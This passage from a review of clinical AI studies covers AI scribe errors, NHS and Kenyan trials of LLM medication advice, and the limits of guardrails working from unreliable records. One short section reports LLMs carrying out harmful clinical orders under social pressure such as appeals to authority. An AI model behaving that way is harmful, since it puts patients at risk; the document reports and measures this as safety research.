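The rules for using MIMIC required the researchers to run the models on their own computers, so all the readers were open-weight models. The results may differ for the strongest models. The researchers also tested only one round of writing and reading. In a hospital, the new summary would enter the chart, and the next model would read the same unsupported diagnosis in two places.

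No published study seems to trace an error from an AI scribe's draft, through a clinician's signature and a later model's advice, to patient harm. Taylor and colleagues rated notes before clinicians signed them. Liu and colleagues started with text already in the chart and stopped at a summary. In the London case, the false diagnosis led to an invitation, but there is no sign that a second AI model was involved.

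### Are AI notes worse than the ones they replace?

AI scribes could make records safer despite their errors, since clinicians' own notes are often poor. The audit doesn't show whether they do, because it included no notes written by clinicians. Its 31.3% isn't directly comparable to the 86% of notes with errors in Portland, because the two studies covered different kinds of notes and counted errors differently.

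Comparisons of AI-written and human-written notes give mixed results. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, AI notes scored an average of 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and better organised, but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83). The comparison covered only 18 pairs of notes. A larger study of 710 emergency visits, summarised in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, found that AI notes were about as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. In a Kenyan trial, clinicians wrote better notes when they had an AI assistant.

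Other results favour notes written by people. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a vendor's own study, physicians' notes scored modestly higher on average than AI notes. The audit *One note in three* says the study's reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The audit also cites a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases, in which blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every measure.

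Doctors who use scribes are divided as well. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), some physicians said the scribe prevented the slips they make when typing and listening at the same time. Others complained that history and examination findings were missing.

The strongest argument for AI scribes is that they may record more of what patients say. If a patient mentions an old stomach ulcer while talking about something else, a hurried doctor may not write it down. If a scribe does, a later model would have the one fact it needs to advise against ibuprofen. A slightly less accurate note could still lead to safer advice, provided the scribe also recorded the patient's medicines correctly.

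## In real clinics, how much of the harm comes from the record and how much from the model?

In a clinic, nobody knows in advance which entries in a record are wrong or missing, whereas a researcher who deletes an allergy from a test case knows exactly what was removed. When a system gives bad advice in a clinic, someone has to work out afterwards whether a better record or a better model would have prevented it. Studies of real patients contain many examples of both kinds of failure, but they have not yet measured how much of the harm comes from each.

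### Medication reviews in the NHS

Normand and colleagues provide the most detailed analysis of failures. They tested gpt-oss-120b on NHS records from Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England, choosing 300 patients from data on 2.1 million adults. A hundred matched a standard indicator of unsafe prescribing, such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller for someone with a stomach ulcer. Another hundred had similar ages and numbers of medicines but matched no indicator. The last hundred were chosen at random from patients without an indicator, and the model had flagged half of them. They then excluded 23 patients because of data problems or insufficient information, which left 277.

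An experienced clinician reviewed the model's output for each patient and found that 206 had a problem that needed action. The model had flagged all 206 and correctly cleared 59 of the other 71 patients. But it identified exactly the right problems for only 121 of the 206, and proposed a fully correct response for 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly cleared, the model's output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%.

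Normand and colleagues found 178 separate failures and sorted them into five groups. The last column of the table is a judgement about each example, not one of their findings.

| Type of failure | Number | Example | Could a better record have prevented the example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 51 | The model told a woman to stop the contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier | Yes, if it showed whether she was still pregnant |
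| Guidelines applied without regard to the patient | 49 | It recommended calcium and vitamin D for a 90-year-old receiving palliative care | Probably not, since she was on the palliative care register |
| Misunderstanding of British practice | 30 | It treated a split dose of ramipril as an accidental duplicate | Perhaps, with a remark explaining the dose |
| Factual error | 25 | It described a heart drug as an opioid | No |
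| Unsafe sequence of steps | 23 | It advised stopping amitriptyline at once instead of over several weeks | No |

A clinician judged that, if someone had followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% of these failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could have caused severe harm, and none was likely to cause a death. Reviews of long-term medicines may offer fewer chances for serious harm than emergency care does.

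Normand and colleagues mainly blame the model's reasoning, because 153 of the 178 failures were contextual. But the five groups classify failures by how the advice went wrong, and a contextual failure can happen because the model overlooked the context or because the record didn't contain it. We therefore can't tell from this count whether the records were mostly good enough.

### Would a fuller record have helped?

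In two cases grouped under misunderstood British practice, the record contained the information that the model missed. A 95-year-old man had two ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, on his list of current prescriptions. The model warned of a dangerous duplication, although according to a remark on the prescription, one drug was a substitute until the other came back into stock. An 84-year-old woman had instructions to stop simvastatin while she took an antibiotic, but the model missed them and treated the simvastatin as active.

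The third patient was a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes and no insulin on her record. The model recommended starting insulin urgently. But people with type 1 diabetes can't survive for long without insulin, so she must already have been getting it, probably from a hospital whose prescriptions do not appear in the primary care record. A complete medication list would have prevented this error, and so would a model that inferred, as any doctor would, that she was already taking insulin.

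The error with the split dose of ramipril is easier to attribute to the model, because the record entries were correct and the model's instructions covered split doses. A remark on the prescription might still have helped, but the model had missed such remarks for other patients.

The advice to restart four drugs in the frail 80-year-old also looks more like a failure of the model than of the record. The model's instructions included a rule that missing preventive medicines do not call for action in patients with very high frailty or a limited life expectancy. Her case summary gives a 69% risk of death, which was good reason to apply the rule. Nobody knows whether an entry about her goals of care would have changed the advice, but the model still recommended supplements for the 90-year-old on the palliative care register.

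Other failures depended on facts the model could not have known. In 42 patients, the largest subgroup, it acted without first gathering information. One of these patients took methotrexate for a rheumatic disease along with a painkiller that interacts with it. The model recommended withholding the methotrexate, which could have caused a relapse. The right step was to ask the specialist who prescribed it.

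The model had no way to ask anyone, though, and its instructions discouraged caution. They ruled out advice to "consider" a change and any referral that did not state what needed to happen. Normand and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the overconfidence. The one failure that could have caused severe harm was advice to stop verapamil immediately, for a 76-year-old woman who probably took it to control her heart rate. The instructions included a sample answer that began "Stop verapamil immediately". The model may have been imitating it, in which case the fault lay with the people who wrote the prompt.

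The published counts allow a rough split between harm from the model and harm from the record. Of the 178 failures, 52 (29%) would probably have happened with any record: 25 factual errors, about 19 misread duplicate prescriptions, and eight cases in which the model stopped a drug too abruptly or without arranging a replacement. In another 54 (30%), the model acted before gathering information, and a fuller record might have supplied what it needed. The remaining 72 are hard to assign without reading each chart. The ratio of six contextual failures to one factual failure is therefore not a ratio of model errors to record errors.

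### What the reviewer could not see

The study was also unlikely to detect errors in the records. The reviewing clinician worked from the same coded data as the model, so a dose based on a wrongly recorded weight would have counted as correct. The 23 exclusions probably removed some of the worst charts. The data contained no clinical notes and only part of the hospital records, so many contradictions would not have been visible.

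The best evidence of unreliable records in this study comes from its preparation. Normand and colleagues had hoped to grade the model against medication reviews that British doctors had already done. Some of those reviews carried a code for a problem, such as a recommendation to stop a drug, and others carried a code for no problem. Medication changes should have been much more common after reviews coded as finding a problem, but 30.8% of medicines changed within three months of those reviews and 30.2% within three months of the others. Either doctors seldom acted on their reviews or the codes did not reflect what the reviews had found. In both cases, the code is almost no help to a system in predicting whether a patient's medication later changed.

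Another weakness is that the clinician saw the model's answer before judging the patient. To estimate the effect, the researchers ran the model ten times on each chart and calculated that a fresh run would match the clinician's judgment about whether the patient needed action in 87.8% of cases. The run the clinician had seen matched it in 95.7%. The gap suggests that the clinician tended to go along with the answer they had seen.

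The repeated runs also give the clearest evidence that the model is partly at fault. An automated scorer rated each output from 0 to 1, and the best and worst of ten runs on the same chart differed by 0.55 on average. The chart did not change between runs, so the variation has to come from the model, although an ambiguous chart may make such swings more likely.

Scores on the same charts also varied widely between models, averaging 0.459 for gpt-oss-120b, 0.334 for the smaller gpt-oss-20b and 0.239 for MedGemma 27B. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b scored slightly lower (0.435). The comparison favours gpt-oss-120b, however, because the answer key came from the clinician's comments on that model's output.

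The model scored lower on complicated patients, and either the model or the records could explain why. On the clinician's ratings, it scored 0.83 for patients with up to four medicines and 0.65 for those with 15 or more. Decisions about patients who take many medicines are harder, but these patients also have longer charts with more room for mistakes.

### One visit at a time in Kenya

The NHS model read records that often went back many years, while a model used in Kenya based its advice on little more than what the clinician had just typed. Penda Health, a private company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, added a GPT-4o assistant to its record system in early 2024. When a clinician pressed a button, the assistant read the notes from the visit and commented on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but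 are not doctors. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024.

The physicians found hallucinations in 50 visits (3.4%). The largest group with a clear explanation, 14 of the 50, involved acronyms or drug names. In one, the model took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision, when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". Colleagues read ambiguous entries like this without trouble. Writing out the words in the record or listing local abbreviations in the prompt would have prevented the mistake.

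Other hallucinations had less to do with the notes. In eight visits the model misinterpreted a measurement, such as by treating an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. In another eight it contradicted the note. In one of these, it stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the note did not mention hydration, which is also imputation. For the remaining 20, the reviewers did not explain clearly enough what was wrong.

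Harmful advice was more common than hallucination. The physicians found harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%) and considered 37 of these cases major. The most frequent problems were unsuitable medicines (54) and failing to mention an important possible diagnosis (37). In 67 of the 115 visits, the final note wholly or partly reflected the advice. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

The assistant also made some visits safer. The clinicians' original notes had raised safety concerns in 547 visits, compared with 115 visits in which the assistant gave harmful advice. In 118 visits (8.0% of the total), the assistant's advice led the clinician to reduce the risk. The abstract describes the risk as fully mitigated in all 118, but the detailed results show that it was fully mitigated in only 67 and partly mitigated in the other 51.

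Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This contrast may be less alarming than it looks. When the researchers reviewed the 37 major cases, they found that in most of them the model had failed to flag an error, as when its output supported a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's note. A clinician can be counted as adopting such advice without changing anything. Many of the 37 cases were also matters of judgement, and one reviewer contributed ten of them.

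Such cases are hard to attribute to either the record or the model. The clinician made the mistake, it entered the record, and the model did not flag it. A better note would have kept the mistake out of the prompt, but Penda Health installed the assistant to catch mistakes like this.

The study's physicians rated 17% of the notes as high quality, 60% as acceptable, 19% as needing significant improvement and 4% as totally inadequate. Safety concerns rose as quality fell, from 14% of the high-quality notes to 63% of the totally inadequate ones. This is weaker evidence that bad records are dangerous than it appears, because the concerns were about the clinician's own plan, before the assistant had given any advice. A rushed or inexperienced clinician may write a poor note and also choose a poor treatment. The same reviewers also rated both the notes and the plans, so a sloppy note may have made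 them more suspicious of the plan.

The main results break down the model's harmful advice by patient age. It would be more useful to know the rate of harmful advice at each level of note quality.

### Better notes, but similar outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the same clinics that tested whether the assistant helped patients. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a new version of the assistant, which gave feedback automatically and marked its level of concern in green, yellow or red. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

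Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assistant group and 2.0% in the control group. Failures included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but plausible values ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial could reliably detect an effect only if it cut failures by roughly half or more. Across both groups, six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the assistant.

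Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and found that clinical officers with the assistant wrote more comprehensive notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher on each measure.

The assistant changed the note and the advice at the same time, so the trial can't isolate the effect of either or show that better records do little for patients. Clinicians could also copy the assistant's suggestions into the note, so a more comprehensive note may contain more of the model's text without containing more facts about the patient. The reviewers had no independent account of the patient to compare the note with.

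An earlier study of about 40,000 visits at Penda Health suggests that documentation matters. Normand and colleagues report that clinicians with an almost identical tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Agweyu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to more complete documentation. This again relies on separating two things that changed together, so it is suggestive at best.

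Physicians in the trial also reviewed 1,000 visits in which the assistant had raised a red alert. They rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe in 918 of them and as unsafe to some degree in 42. They judged the advice against what the clinician had recorded, so it could still have looked safe if a mother had misremembered her child's symptoms or the clinician had typed the wrong weight.

### The same cases with different models

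Comparing models on identical cases gives a firmer estimate of the model's share of the harm, because every model gets the same information. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 31 LLMs on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians had rated 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient.

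The worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 8.7%. Switching from the worst to the best would have cut the number of cases with such errors by about three-fifths, with the same case information. The remaining errors could be due to the best model's own limits or to gaps in the case descriptions. Wu and colleagues also had other models review and revise the first model's advice. On the same cases, the best teams of three scored 8.0 percentage points higher on safety than the best single models.

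About 77% of the severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed, such as a critical test. For comparison, the researchers included an imaginary adviser that only offered reassurance, and it risked severe harm in more cases than any of the models did. A system that recommended nothing whenever a record was doubtful would therefore not be safe either.

Ten physicians also answered 30 of the cases, using the internet and reference works but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 points higher on safety than the physicians did. The test used written cases, whereas in practice the doctors could have opened the chart or spoken to the patient.

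The NOHARM cases were tidier than real requests. Physicians selected them partly because they contained enough detail, and in 61% of cases the specialists who checked them added missing details or made small changes to the recommended answers. NOHARM therefore comes fairly close to showing how models perform on a repaired record. The models, which dated from 2024 and 2025, still made serious mistakes, though current ones probably make fewer.

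### Notes that never reach the model

Some failures come from the software that selects which notes the LLM receives, rather than from the record or the LLM. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a study of a tool with such software at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York. The tool, made by Epic, a large American supplier of record systems, produced 706 summaries in seven hospitals and used an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes.

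*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports that an older Epic tool at UC San Diego Health was limited by design to discharge summaries and notes by emergency and outpatient physicians. The notes and the summary together could not exceed 8,192 tokens. If only a nurse had recorded a patient's old ulcer, the model would not have received that information.

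A well-chosen 5.8% of the notes could cover most of what matters, partly because about half the text in American notes duplicates earlier text. But a doctor who reads the summary can't tell whether a fact is missing from the chart or only from the selection. Someone investigating an error later would find the ulcer in the chart and might blame the LLM for omitting it, even though the LLM never received the note.

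The Mount Sinai researchers also used an automated hallucination detector, which flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in the summaries. That is far more than the 0.8% of facts that Cahoon and colleagues found unfaithful at Stanford, using different models and a different method. In a trial run on only five summaries, the detector's labels matched physicians' labels on 96.95% of statements. Even at that level of agreement, detector errors could account for up to about a quarter of the flagged statements.

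The tool was also inconsistent. When it regenerated a summary, the old and new versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Any notes added between the two versions may explain some of the differences, but where none were added, the record can't be the reason.

### The same patients with two records

To separate the causes, researchers would need to run the same model on the same patients twice, once with the record as they found it and once with a corrected record. Suppose that H_found is the share of patients who get harmful advice with the original record, and H_corrected the share with the corrected one. Then

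H_found − H_corrected

is the harm that correcting the record prevents, and H_corrected is the harm that remains for other reasons, chiefly the model.

The NHS results show what such a study would need to get right. It would need several runs per patient, because runs can differ so much. It should keep patients with poor records in the sample, since correcting those records could matter most. The reviewers would have to know the true facts about each patient but not which record the model had read, and they should decide on the right treatment before seeing any advice. If the model asks for a missing fact instead of guessing, that should usually count as safe. The researchers should also log which notes the software passed on, so that they can tell when it selected the wrong ones.

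Even this experiment would not divide the harm neatly between the record and the model. In the case of the woman with type 1 diabetes, adding insulin to her record would have prevented the bad advice, but so would using a better model with the same record. The researchers would attribute the failure to whichever of the two they changed, and they would be right either way.

Suppose a model gives harmful advice to ten patients. Correcting their records prevents six of these failures, switching to a better model prevents seven, and doing both prevents nine. The record's share is then 60% and the model's 70%, which add up to more than 100% because either change alone would have prevented some of the failures. A full study would therefore test both models on both the original and the corrected records. A hospital could use the results to compare the harm each change prevents and its cost, which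 is more useful than a single percentage.

The hardest part is producing the corrected record. Someone would have to ask patients what they take and what they want from treatment (the Dutch nurses asked only about medicines), and then obtain the missing letters and prescriptions from other hospitals. Normand and colleagues had no time for this because they lost access to the data less than a month after finalising their system.

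Researchers have come closer to answering this question with patients' own accounts of their symptoms. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three LLMs identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given a carefully written description. When members of the public described the same kinds of problem to the models in their own words, the figure fell below 34.5%. Poor information did not explain all of the drop, because the models often mentioned the right condition during the conversation but the person left it out of their final answer.

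In another experiment that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, researchers shortened the histories in 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. In 5.2% of cases with complete histories, the models flagged that they could not yet decide. With a fifth of the information, they did so in only 13.8%. The design resembles the comparison of two records, but the patients were simulated and the researchers removed facts deliberately, so it can't show how often real charts lack the facts that matter.

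A cheaper study could use existing material. The NOHARM researchers started from doctors' original questions and repaired many of them before testing any models. Running the same models on the originals, changed only as much as privacy requires, would show how much the repairs helped. It would still miss any error that neither the doctor nor the specialist had noticed.

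## What can a guardrail recover, in principle, from an unreliable record?

The patient in the earlier example weighs 58 kg, but the chart lists 85 kg. A hospital could have a second model check the first model's dose and a third model check the second. Both checking models would approve a dose for 85 kg, because the charted weight is the only one available to them.

A guardrail that reads only the record cannot add information about the patient that the record lacks, however good the model behind it. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing data cannot add information about whatever the data describe. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, mentions that processing can still make a calculation manageable or reduce the effect of noise.

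### The data processing inequality

Let T be the truth about a patient, such as whether they are allergic to penicillin, and R the record. Let C be anything that software works out from the record, including the advice and any check on the advice. The software has no contact with the patient except through the record, so the chain runs T → R → C. The inequality is then

I(T; C) ≤ I(T; R)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the record has nothing to do with the patient's allergy, and at its highest if the record settles the question.

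Suppose two patients have identical charts, but only one of them is allergic. Software that receives only the chart gets the same input both times, so it has to treat both patients alike. Randomness doesn't help, since a coin toss is as likely to favour the wrong patient as the right one. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a paper about the stored memories of AI agents, proves the same limit for automated checkers, which can't tell two cases apart if they differ only in a detail that an earlier step deleted.

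A related theorem by the statistician David Blackwell covers harm, which mutual information doesn't measure. As *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) explains, adding noise to data can never lower the smallest expected loss that a decision maker can achieve, whatever losses they assign to different mistakes. The accuracy ceiling that Chowdhury and colleagues calculated for hospital readmissions is a special case of the same idea.

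### An invented example

Suppose 10,000 patients are due to receive penicillin and 300 of them are allergic to it. The allergy field records a penicillin allergy for 240 of those 300, and also for 700 patients who are not allergic. These numbers are invented.

| | Allergy listed | Field blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Not allergic | 700 | 9,000 | 9,700 |
| Total | 940 | 9,060 | 10,000 |

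A rule that reads this field and never malfunctions stops penicillin for 240 allergic patients, misses another 60, and blocks it for 700 people who aren't allergic. A second check on the same field reads the same 940 entries and 9,060 blanks, so it doesn't correct any of these errors.

The hospital could make the guardrail stricter only by blocking penicillin for patients whose field is blank. Blocking it for all of them would protect the 60 who are allergic but deny penicillin to another 9,000 who could safely take it. Blocking it for a random half would protect about 30 and deny it to about 4,500 who could safely take it. No rule based on this field can pick out the 60, because the field is blank for the other 9,000 too. In terms of mutual information, the field removes about a third of the uncertainty over who is allergic (0.065 of 0.194 bits), and no check on the field can remove more.

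Suppose a nurse asks the 9,060 patients with a blank field whether they are allergic, and 90% of the 60 who are allergic say so. The nurse would identify 54 of them. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the patients' memories provide information about T that the field did not contain.

Asking patients also produces errors. If 2% of the 9,000 others reported an allergy they don't have, 180 more people would lose penicillin needlessly. The 90% may also be too high. Some fields are blank because a nurse has already asked and the patient said no, and a patient who has forgotten a childhood reaction will probably say no again.

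About three-quarters of the invented allergy labels are wrong, and real ones may be even less reliable. According to *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling*, a review of ways to remove false labels, 5% to 15% of hospital patients say they are allergic to penicillin. More than 90% of those patients have no confirmed allergy, though some unconfirmed allergies are real.

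### Reusing the record or adding to it

The important difference between guardrails is therefore whether they use information that the first model did not. A second model that reviews the advice, a vote among ten runs of the model, and a rule that compares the dose with the listed weight all reuse the record. Asking the patient, calling the pharmacy, running a new blood test or getting a letter from another hospital adds new information. A clinician's review also adds new information if the clinician talks to the patient, but not if the clinician only reads the record, as in the NHS study.

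In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) calculates how much the independence of checks matters. Suppose an answer has a 55% chance of being right, and a check passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An answer that passes is then right 83% of the time. If it also passes a second check of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first check's, the figure rises to 95%. If the second check only repeats the first, the figure stays at 83%.

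A hospital that treats repeated checks of the same record as independent will be too confident in the result. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, demonstrated this outside medicine, using invented memos about the revenue of fictional companies. Each memo misstated the revenue slightly, and the small language model that read it made errors of its own. Bara combined the readings as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one reading, the range contained it in 94.0% of cases. With 32 readings of the same memo, the range was much narrower and contained the true revenue in only 26.3% of cases. With 16 readings, each of a separate memo, it did so in 92.7%.

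Bara's model of this experiment also separates errors in the source from errors in the reading. If σ² is the variance of the source's error and ν² that of each reading's error, the average of m independent readings has an error variance of

σ² + ν²/m

Having the model read a chart more times shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. Repeated readings can therefore correct some of the model's misreadings, but none of the chart's own mistakes. Even the second term shrinks slowly if the model keeps making the same misreading. In the experiment, 32 readings reduced the variance by only 18%. If the reading errors had been independent, the reduction would have been 65%.

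The same problem arises inside a chart. Suppose two notes both record heart failure, each is right 70% of the time, and the probability of heart failure was 50% beforehand. The probability is now 84.5% if the second doctor diagnosed it independently, but only 70% if the second doctor copied the first note. Bara proves that no method can always give the right answer from the contents of such reports alone. A model would also need data on where each entry came from, which is a reason to make records traceable.

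### Why checks on the record can still help

The inequality limits a check to what its input contains, and the allergy field is only a small part of a chart. According to *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling*, laboratory results, notes and flowsheets (tables of bedside observations) can also contain information about allergies and tolerated drugs, but they do not feed the allergy section. If 20 of the 60 missed patients have an old letter describing their reaction, a search of the whole chart could find them. It might also find that some of the 700 wrongly labelled patients have since taken amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without trouble. Software that has only the chart could not find the other 40 missed patients.

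Medical knowledge can also expose a bad entry, such as the temperature of 13.7°C in a scribe's note, or a gap, such as the missing insulin of the NHS patient with type 1 diabetes. Bara points out that a model's training can itself act as evidence, since a model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct it from what it already knows. But training normally supplies only general knowledge, not facts about an individual patient. The inequality already holds for a reader who has all of that general knowledge, so better medical knowledge brings a system closer to the limit but doesn't raise it.

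Most systems are probably well below the limit, because the inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In theory it contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it. They define a measure of information that accounts for the reader's limits, and processing can increase it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, likewise argue that computation can create information for a limited reader. Similarly, a model learns nothing from a letter in a 20-million-token record if it never retrieves the letter, and a better search would help the model without adding anything to the record.

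Chowdhury and colleagues' best predictor of readmission already performed almost as well as its data allowed, so a further check on the same data could hardly have improved it. LLMs that give advice seem to have much more room for improvement, judging by how widely the NHS model's scores varied between runs on the same chart.

A check can recover information the model missed only if it goes back to the chart. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the data processing inequality to models that reason in several rounds. If each round works only from the previous round's output, information about the original evidence can't grow and will often shrink. This limit doesn't apply if a later round rereads the evidence. A reviewer that receives only a summary can't recover what the summary left out.

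### When to defer

A system that can't tell which patients are allergic can still abstain. Abstaining replaces an unnoticed error with a delay that someone can see and act on, although it doesn't identify the 60 patients.

The usual rule for when to do this goes back to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970, according to *Answer or Abstain* (2026). Let p be the probability that proceeding is a mistake, H the harm if it is, and c the cost of deferring, in the same units as H. A correct decision costs nothing, as in the version given by *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). Proceeding then has an expected cost of p × H and deferring costs c, so the system should defer when

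p × H > c

For a patient with a blank allergy field, the probability of a penicillin allergy, p, is 60/9,060, or 0.66%. Suppose asking does 2 units of harm. If giving penicillin to an allergic patient does 100 units of harm, the expected harm of proceeding is 0.66 units, so the system should proceed. If it does 1,000 units, the expected harm is 6.6 units, so the system should ask. Asking and proceeding have the same expected harm when giving penicillin to an allergic patient does 302 units of harm.

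This assumes that asking finds every allergy. If it finds only 90% of them, the break-even point rises slightly, to 336. At a harm of 1,000, asking is still clearly better. The harm from giving penicillin to all 9,060 patients would total 60,000 units, while asking them all would add up to 18,120 units for the questions plus 6,000 for the six allergies they miss. Preventing a rare but serious error can therefore justify asking about 150 patients for each one who is allergic.

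Hospitals may find it hard to quantify how bad a delay is. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) shows that a hospital could instead set the highest acceptable risk among the cases the system decides, or the smallest share of cases it must decide (its coverage). In each version of the problem, the best strategy is to rank the cases by expected harm and defer those above a threshold. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls this approach selective classification. It gives up coverage for accuracy, and is also known as selective prediction.

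But the system can rank cases only if it has some information that separates them, and it has none for the 9,060 blank fields. If the nurses had time for only 3,000 questions, the system would have to choose the patients at random, and the questions would find about 18 of the 60. Adjusting its confidence scores wouldn't help. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) found that the usual adjustments rescale the scores but rarely change the order of the cases.

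### When nobody knows the error rate

The rule also needs a reasonable estimate of p. With a harm of 1,000 and a burden of 2, the threshold is 0.2%. A system that estimates that only 0.01% of patients with a blank field are allergic would calculate an expected harm of 0.1. It would then apply the rule correctly to a wrong estimate and give penicillin to all 9,060 patients, including the 60 who are allergic. This failure differs from the one in *ClinDet-Bench*, where models often did not detect that a decisive fact was missing.

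The system can't work out p from the field. A second hospital could also have 940 listed allergies and 9,060 blanks, but no allergic patients among those with a blank field. Software that sees only these data must give both hospitals the same estimate, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) uses this kind of argument to prove that, without verified answers, a model can't reliably measure its own calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy). Using another model as the judge doesn't solve this problem. Wang goes too far in concluding that self-evaluation provides "exactly zero information" about calibration, because the proof concerns the worst case. In Wang's own tests, three models' confidence helped predict which of their answers were right. Still, a hospital that has never checked its allergy field can't rule out the worst case.

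*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class of case, but choosing good thresholds again requires cases with known answers.

A hospital can get those by checking a sample. Wang estimates that detecting an error affecting a share p of cases takes roughly 1/p verified cases, or about 150 here. That is a bare minimum, since a random sample of 150 patients with a blank field would have only a 63% chance of including at least one who is allergic. A sample of about 450 would raise the chance to 95%. Asking 450 patients is far less work than asking all 9,060, although the hospital would have to repeat the check whenever its recording habits changed.

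A better record would also let the system defer less often. Suppose the record showed whether anyone had asked about allergies, and 8,000 of the blanks meant "asked, none known", with 10 allergic patients among them. The other 1,060 patients, 50 of them allergic, had never been asked. At a harm of 1,000, the expected harm per patient is 1.25 in the larger group and 47 in the smaller one, so the system should question only the smaller group. It would ask 1,060 questions instead of 9,060, and find 45 of the 60 allergic patients instead of 54.

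## Do instructions and automated checks work when they are tested?

A guardrail can catch mistakes in how the model used the chart, even without new facts about the patient. The simplest guardrails are instructions in the prompt. Others have a second model review the answer, apply fixed rules to it or link it to a source.

### Safety instructions

A safety instruction is text that the software adds to every prompt, such as a rule to query a doubtful order. It helps only if the model could have done better with the facts it had. That was often true in *ClinDet-Bench*, where a cautious prompt made all eight models better at recognising cases that could not be determined.

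A much larger test also found a benefit. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) tested whether 20 LLMs would carry out a harmful order under social pressure, such as an appeal to authority. Short reminders to verify or escalate such requests cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% and helped 19 of the 20 models, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*. But the danger in these cases is in the order, which the model can read. Even with a reminder, the model has much less evidence of danger when the prompt contains a plausible wrong weight or no kidney test.

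Of the 601 cases in that study, 501 were synthetic. In 2026, Aman Sharma, an independent researcher, tested whether instructions that work on synthetic cases also work on real records. He wrote three sets of instructions based on published frameworks from the American standards agency NIST, the Coalition for Health AI and the World Health Organization, and added a fourth based on his own framework, GAIF-4. Teams of LLM agents then worked on 400 synthetic cases and 400 summaries of real intensive-care stays. Half of the summaries came from MIMIC-IV and half from eICU, another public collection of American intensive-care records.

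Sharma calls his main measure the "emergent misinformation rate". It probably counts recommendations that a team of models makes but that no member made alone. "Emergent" has this meaning in a related preprint, described in The Pioneer's *AI teams in hospitals may turn risky, says study*. Such recommendations appeared in 30% to 56% of the preprint's cases, and AI evaluators rated 70% to 87% of them as dangerous.

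The instructions based on the World Health Organization's guidance had opposite effects on synthetic and real cases:

| Model | Cases | Change in the misinformation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Synthetic | −48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MIMIC-IV | +32.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | eICU | +41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MIMIC-IV | +9.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | MIMIC-IV | +8.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | MIMIC-IV | No significant change |
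| Llama 4 Maverick | eICU | +10.3%, not significant after correction for multiple tests |

Sharma reports no significant reduction in any of six comparisons on real records. These seem to be the six comparisons in the table, which all used the same set of instructions, so they are weak evidence about the other three sets.

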